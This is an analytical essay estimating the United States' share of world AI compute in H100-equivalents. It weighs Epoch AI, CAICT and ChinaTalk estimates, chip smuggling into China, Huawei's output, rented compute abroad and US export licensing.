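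American companies could buy well under half of the compute added in 2026 and still keep their majority. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, buyers would add about 30 million H100e in 2026 to the existing 20 million. American companies already had 15.7 million, so they would need only about 31 per cent of the new compute to keep half of the enlarged stock. According to customs figures that Banyan Hill reported, 78 per cent of new compute went to the United States alone in the first half of the year.

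### American chips abroad and foreign chips in America

The customs estimate of 72 per cent covers deliveries up to the middle of 2026. According to the yearly figures behind it, about 68 per cent of the compute delivered by the end of 2025 had gone to the United States. American companies owned at least 79 per cent at that date, about 11 points more than the share located in the country.

Chips that are American on both counts cancel out when one share is subtracted from the other. What remains is:

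ownership share − location share = American-owned compute abroad − foreign-owned compute in the United States

Both terms on the right are shares of world AI compute. American-owned chips abroad count only toward the ownership share, and foreign-owned chips in the United States count only toward the location share. American companies would have about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute abroad, or 2.2 million H100e, if foreign companies owned no AI compute in the United States, and more if they owned any.

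The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, since American hyperscalers commonly build data centres abroad. The 11-point gap is the difference between two separate estimates, and error could account for much of it. The customs records and the cluster list also differed by about 11 points in early 2025, when both measured location.

The American companies in the table and the Chinese companies together own about 84 per cent of the world's AI compute. Most of the Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, so foreign-owned chips in the United States must come almost entirely from the other 16 per cent. Even if all of that 16 per cent were foreign-owned and in the United States, American companies would still own 52 of the 68 percentage points of world compute located there.

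On these estimates, the United States still has a majority if a chip counts as American only when it is both American-owned and in the United States. The margin is thin in the extreme case where all foreign-owned chips are in the United States, and an error of a few points in either estimate could erase it. But that case is very unlikely, because sovereign AI projects exist to build computing capacity elsewhere and smuggled chips are in China. If the sovereign projects hold about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute and keep it outside the United States, at least 62 per cent meets both tests.

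### What a headquarters gives a government

Liu and Turobov (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, apply the same distinction to the whole AI supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. They divide the chain into 137 elements, such as chip design, helium and data-centre capacity, and record separately whether firms based in a country supply each element and whether the work takes place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland, while Vietnamese companies supply one and four are produced in Vietnam.

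These counts measure how many kinds of activity a country takes part in. A country gets one position for an element whether it has one small supplier or several huge ones, so the counts can't confirm or contradict a claim about its share of world compute. But Liu and Turobov attach a caution to the counts that matters here: neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its plant is enough to establish government control.

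The caution applies to both American majorities. When American-owned chips are abroad, the US government shares authority over them with the host government. American-owned chips in the United States involve no foreign host or owner, but the companies still decide what runs on them unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

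## The view that no American majority has been shown

Almost every estimate above 70 per cent traces back to Epoch AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, or 中国信息通信研究院), a think tank under China's industry ministry, calculates world shares by its own method. It gave the United States 41 per cent of the world's computing power in 2023 and China 31 per cent. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put the American share at 46 per cent and the Chinese share at 21 per cent at a conference in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

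These are the doubters' best numbers. Their other evidence is mostly figures compiled for other purposes, and several of those don't measure AI compute.

### What CAICT counts

CAICT's method, set out in its blue book *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), starts from shipments of AI servers, meaning servers with an accelerator chip of any kind. It multiplies each year's shipments by the average speed of an AI server that year and adds up six years:

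AI compute = sum over the past six years of (AI servers shipped × average speed per server)

The shipment numbers come from market-research firms such as IDC and TrendForce. CAICT handles ordinary servers the same way and takes its supercomputer data from public rankings. According to the English translation of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, the general-purpose figures exclude personal computers and phones.

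The results for 2023 are in exaflops (billion billion operations a second), which CAICT converts to 32-bit precision.

| Kind of computing | World total | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 875 | 43% | 33% |
| Ordinary servers | 497 | 36% | 28% |
| Supercomputers | 25 | 54% | 20% |
| All three | 1,397 | 41% | 31% |

The 41 per cent includes ordinary servers, but the American share of AI servers alone was only two points higher, still short of a majority. Ordinary servers have also become a small part of the total. By June 2025, AI servers supplied 3,846 of the world's 4,495 exaflops, or about 85 per cent, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on CAICT's next edition.

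That edition gives China 21 per cent of all computing power, as Wu did, so his 46 per cent for the United States probably also describes June 2025. If the American share of ordinary servers was still 36 per cent, the United States had about 48 per cent of the AI part. Epoch AI's customs data imply about 66 per cent for the same month, assuming the yearly path described earlier. The two estimates of AI compute itself therefore differ by about 18 percentage points.

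### Why the American share comes out low

CAICT's estimate depends heavily on the average speed it assigns to a server. By its figures, the world's AI compute grew by about 420 exaflops in 2023 on shipments of 1.18 million AI servers, or roughly 357 trillion operations a second for each new server. China's grew by about 111 exaflops on 330,000 servers, or 336 trillion each. These calculations ignore the oldest servers, which drop out of the six-year window. CAICT thus appears to have rated the new Chinese servers only about 6 per cent below the world average.

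Treating Chinese servers as nearly average in power may have been nearly fair in 2023, but it would be badly wrong for later years. Banyan Hill's figures from customs data imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. If CAICT was still treating Chinese servers this way in 2025, halving China's total would raise the American share from 48 to about 53 per cent.

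The rest of the gap may have a similar cause outside China. CAICT gave Europe 15 per cent of all computing power in 2023. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe and AI, reports that analysts put Europe's share of AI compute at 6 to 7 per cent in early 2025. A method that assigns similar speeds to servers everywhere overstates the computing power of every region that buys weaker machines and understates that of the country that buys the best ones. CAICT does not publish the average speeds behind its totals, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

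The conversion to 32-bit precision could also affect national shares, unless CAICT applies one fixed factor to every chip. If CAICT instead uses each chip's own 32-bit rating, the conversion shrinks the lead of chips that gain the most from low precision, and American companies own most of the newest ones.

CAICT doesn't seem to be deliberately inflating China's position, since its own series shows China's share falling. China had 33 per cent of the world's computing power in 2022, according to *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023), then 31 per cent in 2023 and 21 per cent by June 2025. The United States overtook China in AI servers only in 2023. By CAICT's method, the United States did not have a majority in 2025 but was moving towards one.

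### China's totals at different precisions

Official Chinese totals can make China look much larger than CAICT's shares do. The industry ministry counted 90 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's National Data Administration counted 1,590 exaflops a year later. The second total is almost eighteen times the first, but actual growth was much smaller. By CAICT's count, China's AI compute grew 96 per cent in the year to June 2025.

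A change in numerical precision probably accounts for most of the jump. Xinhua's *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) gives the 1,590 exaflops at 16 bits, while the ministry's total for 2023 was at 32 bits. The latest count is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), which doesn't state a precision. That count and CAICT's 3,846 exaflops for the world are fifteen months apart and very likely use different precisions, so their ratio of about two-thirds isn't a reliable estimate of China's share of all AI compute.

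The 16-bit figure for the end of 2025 is the most useful of these because it converts to H100-equivalents (H100e). An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit speed, so 1,590 exaflops equal about 1.6 million H100e. That is 8 per cent of Epoch AI's world estimate of 20 million, and close to its estimates for China, which total about 1.7 million including smuggled chips. The conversion overstates China's compute if many of its chips have no 8-bit mode.

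China's National Data Administration presents its figure as a measure of computing infrastructure, so the figure may omit AI servers outside the data centres it tracks. In 2023, CAICT's count of all computing equipment in China was 1.9 times the ministry's count of data-centre capacity. Multiplying the 1.6 million H100e by the same factor gives 3 million. If the United States had 68 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, this larger Chinese total would reduce the US share to about 64 per cent.

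*全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the Chinese trade association 中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会, gives little support to either side. It puts China's share of the world's total computing power at 33 per cent and says that the United States controls over 70 per cent of high-end AI chip 产能 (production capacity). The US figure therefore describes chip manufacturing, not the computing power each country holds. The Chinese figure matches CAICT's share for 2022, but CAICT had published a lower share by the time the report appeared.

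### Electricity

Utilities meter electricity, so using it as a measure avoids having to estimate a chip's speed. But national figures for data centres usually include the buildings that store email, host websites and process payments, so the United States could hold a majority of AI compute without the figures showing it.

Suppose that AI used a fifth of the world's data-centre electricity. Suppose also that the United States used 72 per cent of AI's electricity and 36 per cent of the rest, matching its share of ordinary servers in CAICT's data. Its share of all data-centre electricity would be:

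0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 36% = 43%

An American share of 43 per cent for all data centres would be compatible with a share of 72 per cent for AI. Deriving the second figure from the first would require knowing how much of each country's electricity goes to AI.

A power figure for AI data centres alone is a much better measure of AI compute, although it still overstates the share of countries with inefficient chips. Europe 2031, drawing on Epoch AI's ownership data, gives China 11.5 per cent of AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent measured in H100e. These shares imply that Chinese-owned hardware needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's.

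Even when AI compute is measured in gigawatts, it is hard to arrive at a US share below half. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5 per cent. With China at 11.5 per cent, the remaining countries together would need about a third of the world's AI power capacity to prevent a US majority, and Europe 2031 projects that they will reach only about 11 per cent by the end of the decade.

Estimates of AI's total power use are still rough. Europe 2031 assumes about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips sold by then needed a little over 10 gigawatts. Some of the difference is presumably because the buildings can supply more power than the chips draw.

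### A ranking full of planned sites

TRG Datacenters' widely copied ranking gives the United States 39.7 million of 79 million H100e and places the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. The 79 million total is about five times the world's installed stock in January 2026.

TRG does not say whether it counts planned sites, but its figures make little sense unless it does. It lists about 188,000 AI chips in the Emirates, and each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to supply the computing power it reports there. Voronoi, which republished the ranking, gives South Korea 5.1 million H100e from just over 20,000 chips, or about 250 H100s per chip. No Nvidia chip is nearly that fast. Most likely, the dataset includes the expected computing power of planned sites but often lacks chip counts for them.

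The power figures also fit construction plans better than working machines. TRG lists 6.4 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3 in South Korea, and Europe 2031 describes announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and of 3 and 1 in South Korea. The ten countries in the ranking add up to about 35 gigawatts, more than three times what Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips needed. (Voronoi gives 55 gigawatts, apparently by multiplying 79 million by the 700 watts that one H100 can draw.)

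China ranks seventh with 400,000 H100e, behind India and France, despite having more clusters than any other country. The ranking is also a poor forecast, because it compares huge announced projects in some countries with what appear to be mostly existing machines in China.

A doubter could fairly argue that the share of AI compute located in the United States could fall a long way if the Emirates and Saudi Arabia built everything they have announced and American projects stalled. Europe 2031 describes gigawatt projects in such countries as riskier than those in the United States or Europe. In its default scenario, the United States has slightly less than 70 per cent of AI compute in 2031, measured in gigawatts.

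### Inference capacity instead of peak speed

The H100e could be the wrong unit because it measures peak arithmetic speed, while much of the demand for chips now comes from AI agents, whose work depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, estimates how many requests from these agents a chip can serve at once.

The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the standard workload. Each request includes 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) already processed and stored, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. The index therefore accounts for the size and speed of a chip's memory, the links between chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic. One GB300, from the newest part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has the inference capacity of eight H200s, although its peak-speed advantage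 is much smaller.

By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity on this index, compared with 50 per cent of the world's total peak speed. Relative to peak speed, the index therefore gives Blackwell chips a weight of 1.46 (73 ÷ 50) and other chips an average weight of 0.54 (27 ÷ 50). The report on the index gives no national shares, but these weights allow a rough estimate of them.

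The customs shares by peak speed are 72 per cent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for everyone else. If each had the same proportion of Blackwells, these shares would not change. If China had none and the others had them in equal proportion, the American share would rise to about 76 per cent. It would fall only if other countries' stocks contained a larger proportion of Blackwells than the American stock. In the most extreme case, with every chip outside the United States a Blackwell, the American share would still be 59 per cent.

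The case without Blackwells in China is probably closest to the truth, because export controls have kept most of them out, apart from smuggled chips. The index therefore probably raises the American share by a few points. It also limits how large China's share could be, because Google's newest TPU supplies about 14 per cent of the world's inference capacity, which leaves about 13 per cent for all other non-Blackwell chips, including all of Huawei's.

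The index measures theoretical capacity and ignores software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half as much work as predicted. If all Blackwells fell short by half while other chips performed as expected, Blackwells would supply about 57 per cent of the total, which is still more than their share of peak speed.

### Undisclosed systems

Armies and intelligence agencies do not publish inventories of their computers, and companies disclose only some of theirs. This secrecy is a serious problem for lists of announced clusters, but less so for totals based on chip sales. Epoch AI's sales data include chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei regardless of who bought them, so the world total includes Nvidia chips in a secret data centre even if nobody knows where they are.

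The world total could be larger only if there is hidden hardware that those sales estimates don't cover. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 68 per cent of roughly 20 million H100e. Its share would be half if other countries had another 7.2 million H100e that nobody had counted.

That is more than fifteen times Huawei's estimated output of its leading AI chip in 2025. At the power-to-computing ratio in Epoch AI's estimate, the hidden chips would need about 4.8 gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as New York City uses. Hidden American systems would raise the American share. The size of secret systems is unknown in both countries, but it would be very hard to supply a foreign system that large with chips or power without anyone noticing.

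### Which measures could change the answer

Most of the measures that give the United States a low share could be accurate even if it holds a majority of AI compute. The table sorts the measures by what each would imply if accurate.

| Measure | What it counts | Result if accurate |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT's share of all computing | AI servers, ordinary servers and supercomputers | Does not settle the AI share |
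| Electricity for all data centres | Power for every kind of computing | Does not settle the AI share |
| TRG's ranking | Existing and, almost certainly, planned sites | Does not settle the present share |
| Inference index | What AI chips could do for agents | American majority remains |
| CAICT's share of AI servers | Estimated speed of AI servers shipped over six years | No American majority in 2023, and probably none in mid-2025 |
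| Hidden foreign systems | AI compute missing from sales estimates | No American majority if they exceed about 7 million H100e |

CAICT's estimate of AI server shares is the only published estimate here that would leave the United States without a majority, and it is hard to reconcile with chip sales. CAICT gave China about a fifth of the world's AI compute in June 2025. If China still had a fifth at the end of the year, its official total of 1.6 million H100e would imply a world stock of only 8 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold about 13 million by then.

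The larger estimate of 3 million H100e for China raises the implied world stock to 15 million, still less than the roughly 17 million that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia and Google together. Epoch AI's Nvidia figure agrees fairly well with the chip counts Nvidia has disclosed. CAICT's share can be right only if Epoch AI greatly overestimated chip sales or China has far more AI compute than its government reports.

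## Whether uncounted Chinese compute could undo the majority

China almost certainly has access to more AI compute than its companies disclose. Smugglers bring in restricted Nvidia chips, Chinese firms rent machines abroad, and several small Chinese designers sell chips that Epoch AI's world total leaves out. The highest outside estimate that includes all of this is 4.8 million H100e, compared with a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Even this estimate would probably not undo the American majority, because most of those chips are already in the world total and few of them count toward the American share when chips are assigned by location.

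### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling study estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Every smuggled chip has to leave its lawful route and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI separately estimated the chips diverted and the chips reaching buyers. The two estimates should roughly agree because they cover the same chips.

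For the first flow, diversion, the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000 H100e to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 or so are equivalent to about 111,000 H100e.

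The researchers then reduced the list to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips, the midpoints of the ranges in the study. That leaves about 190,000 H100e. If 80 per cent of the remaining allegations are accurate, and a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the total is:

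190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000 H100e

The full model draws each input many times from a range of possible values. Its median for diversion is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is close to a guess. The researchers based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed anything from 10 to 80 per cent. In the simplified calculation, a 10 per cent rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80 per cent rate gives 190,000.

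The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers on Chinese marketplaces in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a range of 38 to 150 dealers that year and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

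The two medians are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The top of each interval is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the intervals were very likely to overlap, and both estimates use some of the same cases. The comparison is more useful for ruling out very large errors, because several million smuggled H100e would have needed a much bigger Chinese market than reporters found.

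Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which gives a third indication. The larger cases in Epoch AI's study involved roughly 44,000 to 65,000 H100e per billion dollars, so the difference would correspond to 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. That is plausible for one route if the total is 660,000. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, which may be why Chinese customs recorded the servers.

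### Allegations since April 2026

In November 2026 the technology news site The Information alleged that a network around Megaspeed had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* relays the report and values the chips at about $7.5 billion. Most were H100s and H200s, which have the same rated speed, so the total would be roughly 240,000 H100e. Epoch AI had allowed for at most 50,000 diverted chips from Megaspeed in its model.

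Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not verify the allegation. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that the Financial Times found trade records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025. The Financial Times's unnamed sources said that many of the processors went on to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

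If the report is right, the true figure for smuggling is more likely to be in the upper part of Epoch AI's range. But multiplying the new cases by four, as the simplified calculation did with the old ones, would be a mistake because the model already assumed that most smuggling was undetected. Adding all 240,000 H100e to the top of the range, without subtracting any overlap, gives about 1.84 million H100e.

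Documents alone reveal very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips bought by universities and research institutes and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth about $15 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, and the Supermicro indictment alone involves more than 150 times as much money.

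### Why a smuggled chip is usually in the total already

Epoch AI's world total includes an Nvidia chip from the moment Nvidia sells it, so smuggling the chip afterwards adds nothing to the total.

For example, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre after the Taiwanese company Gigabyte shipped it legally to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Counting those chips in China's total instead of Malaysia's changes neither the American share nor the world total.

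Smuggling lowers the American share by location only if the records still place the smuggled chips in the United States, which could happen if someone hides the export. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, alleging that smugglers had declared them as electronic components. The officers did not say where the shipment came from. Servers that left the United States under a similar false label could easily remain in the American total.

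### ChinaTalk's two counts

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese organisations can use, including machines abroad, by adding up four sources of supply.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
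| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote use of data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The first three rows cover chips inside China and total about 1.8 million H100e. That is close to the 1.6 million implied by China's official total for the end of 2025, and to Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.7 million. The agreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI on smuggling is weaker evidence, because both drew on the same work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk extended CNAS's estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS.

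The first row depends heavily on the choice of unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100e. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference because of its memory. Counting each H20 as one H100 would add about 1.3 million H100e to China's total.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train its AI models and serve their users, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is some reassurance that neither had missed most of China's compute, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only within an order of magnitude. An estimate based on demand also can't show where the machines are.

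### Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad

Remote use is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk started with ranges for known projects in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. It added allowances for American, European and other Asian data centres, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

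Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of a Reuters investigation, describes internal Megaspeed records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, some of them with a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. One entry is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems. At about $3.5 million each, these were probably 72-chip racks, which would make about 32,000 chips. ChinaTalk rates a Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100e, so the order would come to roughly 80,000 H100e, or 8 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all remote use. The records do not show who used the compute or that any of the hardware reached China.

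Rented chips belong in a count of what Chinese companies can use, but renting them doesn't change where they are or who owns them. Adding ChinaTalk's million rented H100e to the chips inside China and comparing the total with the American share by location would mix a measure of access with a measure of location.

### Huawei's output

Chinese chipmakers are a more serious challenge to the majority, because the world total omits some of them. Epoch AI's sales data cover Huawei but no other Chinese designer. ChinaTalk's estimates for Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and six smaller companies come to about 200,000 H100e. Adding these chips would raise the world total of 20 million by only 1 per cent.

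Huawei is much larger than China's other AI chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100 equivalents, while Nvidia's expected output is 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or at most about 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimates.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output. Advanced AI chips need stacks of HBM beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's chips in 2026 to use slower memory, and another 430,000 to rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM from abroad.

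*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher estimate of how many processors could be made. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 910C contains two. Twenty million dies would therefore make 10 million 910Cs, or nearly 8 million H100e. That would be a huge addition to world compute, but Huawei would also have to find memory for every chip. The estimate describes what China might be able to build in future years, and there is no sign that it already had such a stock in 2025.

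The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia illustrates Huawei's position. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks each building through satellite images, using signs such as the blur of turning cooling fans. The site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by late December and 141,000 in early 2028. It also puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site, which fits the December figure better than the August one.

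### Licences and deliveries

American exports could also add to China's stock. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, so full delivery would have added roughly 900,000 H100e or somewhat more, about half as much again as China already had inside its borders.

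Deliveries were far smaller. None of the H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. That would be 75,000 to 96,000 chips at the $25,000 to $32,000 that Epoch AI assumed for a Hopper chip in 2024. Nvidia has since halted these shipments, including those Washington had already approved.

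The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a much larger inflow of chips, in which China receives three million H200s in 2026. If the world adds 30 million H100e that year and the United States takes 78 per cent of them, the American share of the world's stock would reach about 74 per cent at the end of 2026. If all three million H200s went to China instead of the United States, that share would be 68 per cent.

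### Seven to one or sixteen to one

The size of the American lead over China depends heavily on which Epoch AI dataset one uses. In the customs estimate, the United States has 72 per cent of AI compute and China about 10, a ratio of 7 to 1. In the ownership data, American companies own about 79 per cent and Chinese companies just over 5, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

The ownership data leave smuggled chips out of China's total. Without them, Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, while American companies owned 15.7 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's total to 1.7 million and lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute to about 9 to 1.

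The switch from ownership to location accounts for some of the rest. If the United States had a 68 per cent share at that date, about 13.6 million H100e were located there, and the ratio by location is 8 to 1. Adding the 200,000 H100e from the smaller Chinese chipmakers to China's total lowers the ratio to 7 to 1. The exact match is partly luck, since the customs estimate runs to mid-2026 and may have missed some of the smuggled chips.

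A ratio based on use would be lower still. If Chinese companies rent all of their million H100e from American owners, the American lead in compute available for use falls to about 5 to 1.

### How much compute it would take

The error needed to remove the American majority can be calculated from the world total *T* and the American share *s*. By the recorded figures, the United States has *sT*.

Suppose first that some of this compute is really in another country. The world total doesn't change, so the majority disappears when the misplaced compute reaches:

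(*s* − 0.5) × *T*

Now suppose that the American compute is where the records place it, but there is other compute abroad that nobody has counted. This increases the world total, and the United States falls to half when the uncounted compute reaches:

(2*s* − 1) × *T*

The second number is always twice the first. A misplaced chip has double the effect because it both reduces the American total and adds to everyone else's.

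| American share before correction | Misplaced compute needed | Uncounted compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 million H100e | 8 million H100e |
| 60% | 2 million H100e | 4 million H100e |
| 55% | 1 million H100e | 2 million H100e |

If the world total is 20 million H100e and the American share is 70 per cent, smuggling falls well short of the 4 million H100e needed to erase the majority. Even if every smuggled chip were still counted as American, correcting the count would lower the share only to 67 per cent at the median smuggling estimate, and to 62 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asian buyers whose chips were never counted as American.

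Uncounted compute would have to total 8 million H100e to undo the US majority. Most of it would have to be Chinese hardware, since the world total already includes Nvidia's sales. But 8 million H100e is almost nine times ChinaTalk's estimate of what all Chinese designers have supplied. That much hardware would fill about 99 sites the size of Horinger in August 2026, and at Horinger's efficiency the computing equipment alone would need about 17 gigawatts.

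Even if all 4.8 million H100e at the top of ChinaTalk's range were missing from the world total, the United States would still have 56 per cent. Most of that compute is already counted, because it consists largely of chips from Nvidia and Huawei.

The majority looks less secure if the American share is 60 per cent, the lowest yearly figure in the customs data for 2022 to 2024. If smuggling was also at the top of Epoch AI's range, records still placed all 1.6 million smuggled H100e in the United States, and the world total omitted another 1.1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips, the American share would be just over 49 per cent. But this requires several unlikely errors that all overstate the American share, and at least one is known not to have occurred, because the total includes Huawei's chips. With the median estimate of smuggling, half of it wrongly credited to the United States, and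 200,000 uncounted H100e from the smaller Chinese designers, the share would be about 58 per cent.

If the American share were 55 per cent, smuggled chips alone could undo the majority, because the 1 million H100e needed is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute. But 55 per cent is much lower than any of the chip-based estimates for the end of 2025.

Compute that Chinese firms rent from American companies has to be subtracted from the American-owned share. American companies owned about 79 per cent of the world's AI compute. Subtracting 1.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese renting, would still leave 70 per cent of the world total. Customers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere also rent from American companies, but nobody has published a full count of how much they use.

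The amounts needed to undo the majority also grow with the world's stock. If the stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the American share is 74 per cent, that would take 12 million misplaced or 24 million uncounted H100e. Huawei is expected to produce less than 1 million H100e that year.

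## The view that a national majority crosses the line

Even Google has only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins et al., and it competes with the other large owners. Nevertheless, the case for treating the United States as a single holder is strongest from other countries' point of view. A Malaysian company that wants 50,000 advanced chips can ask several American suppliers for a price, but whichever it chooses, it needs the US government's permission.

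### One legal order

The argument has four steps:

1. The companies that own most of the world's AI compute are American and have to obey American law.
2. American law also determines which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, including chips from factories outside the United States.
3. A buyer that Washington turns down can't get the chips by going to a different American company.
4. Other countries therefore depend on one gatekeeper for AI compute, however fiercely the companies compete.

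American companies own about 79 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the first step is fairly secure. The second step depends on who designed the chips, and American companies designed roughly 95 per cent of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese designers have supplied about 900,000 H100e out of a world stock of about 20 million, and almost all the rest comes from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. A country that wants AI compute without American permission has to get it from the other 5 per cent, most of which China needs itself.

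Competition does little to weaken this kind of control. Rival suppliers can undercut each other on price, but none can lawfully sell without the required licence. A private cartel would be harder to sustain, because each member could gain by selling to a customer the others had refused.

Licensing also explains how a majority could last. The United States owns most of the installed chips, and licensing gives it a say over where new ones go. Without that say, its advantage would be short-lived, because the world's stock is growing so fast.

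The fourth step is too strong if it means that Washington controls compute the way an owner does. A licensing office can refuse a sale, but it can't tell Google which model to train. The reasoning behind the majority threshold was about somebody directing a huge AI workforce, and refusing sales doesn't give Washington that power. Refusals can keep everyone else's AI workforce small, though, and a foreign government may care more about that than about which American company runs the largest one.

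### The export rules up to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first major rule on advanced AI chips in October 2022. It updated the controls in October 2023 and three times in 2024, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie. The rules mainly targeted China, but the 2023 update extended the licence requirement to several other groups of countries to close off indirect routes to China.

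BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Exceptions and quotas determined how many chips each buyer could have. Harithas (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes that the framework dictated who could import chips, how many, and where they could deploy them.

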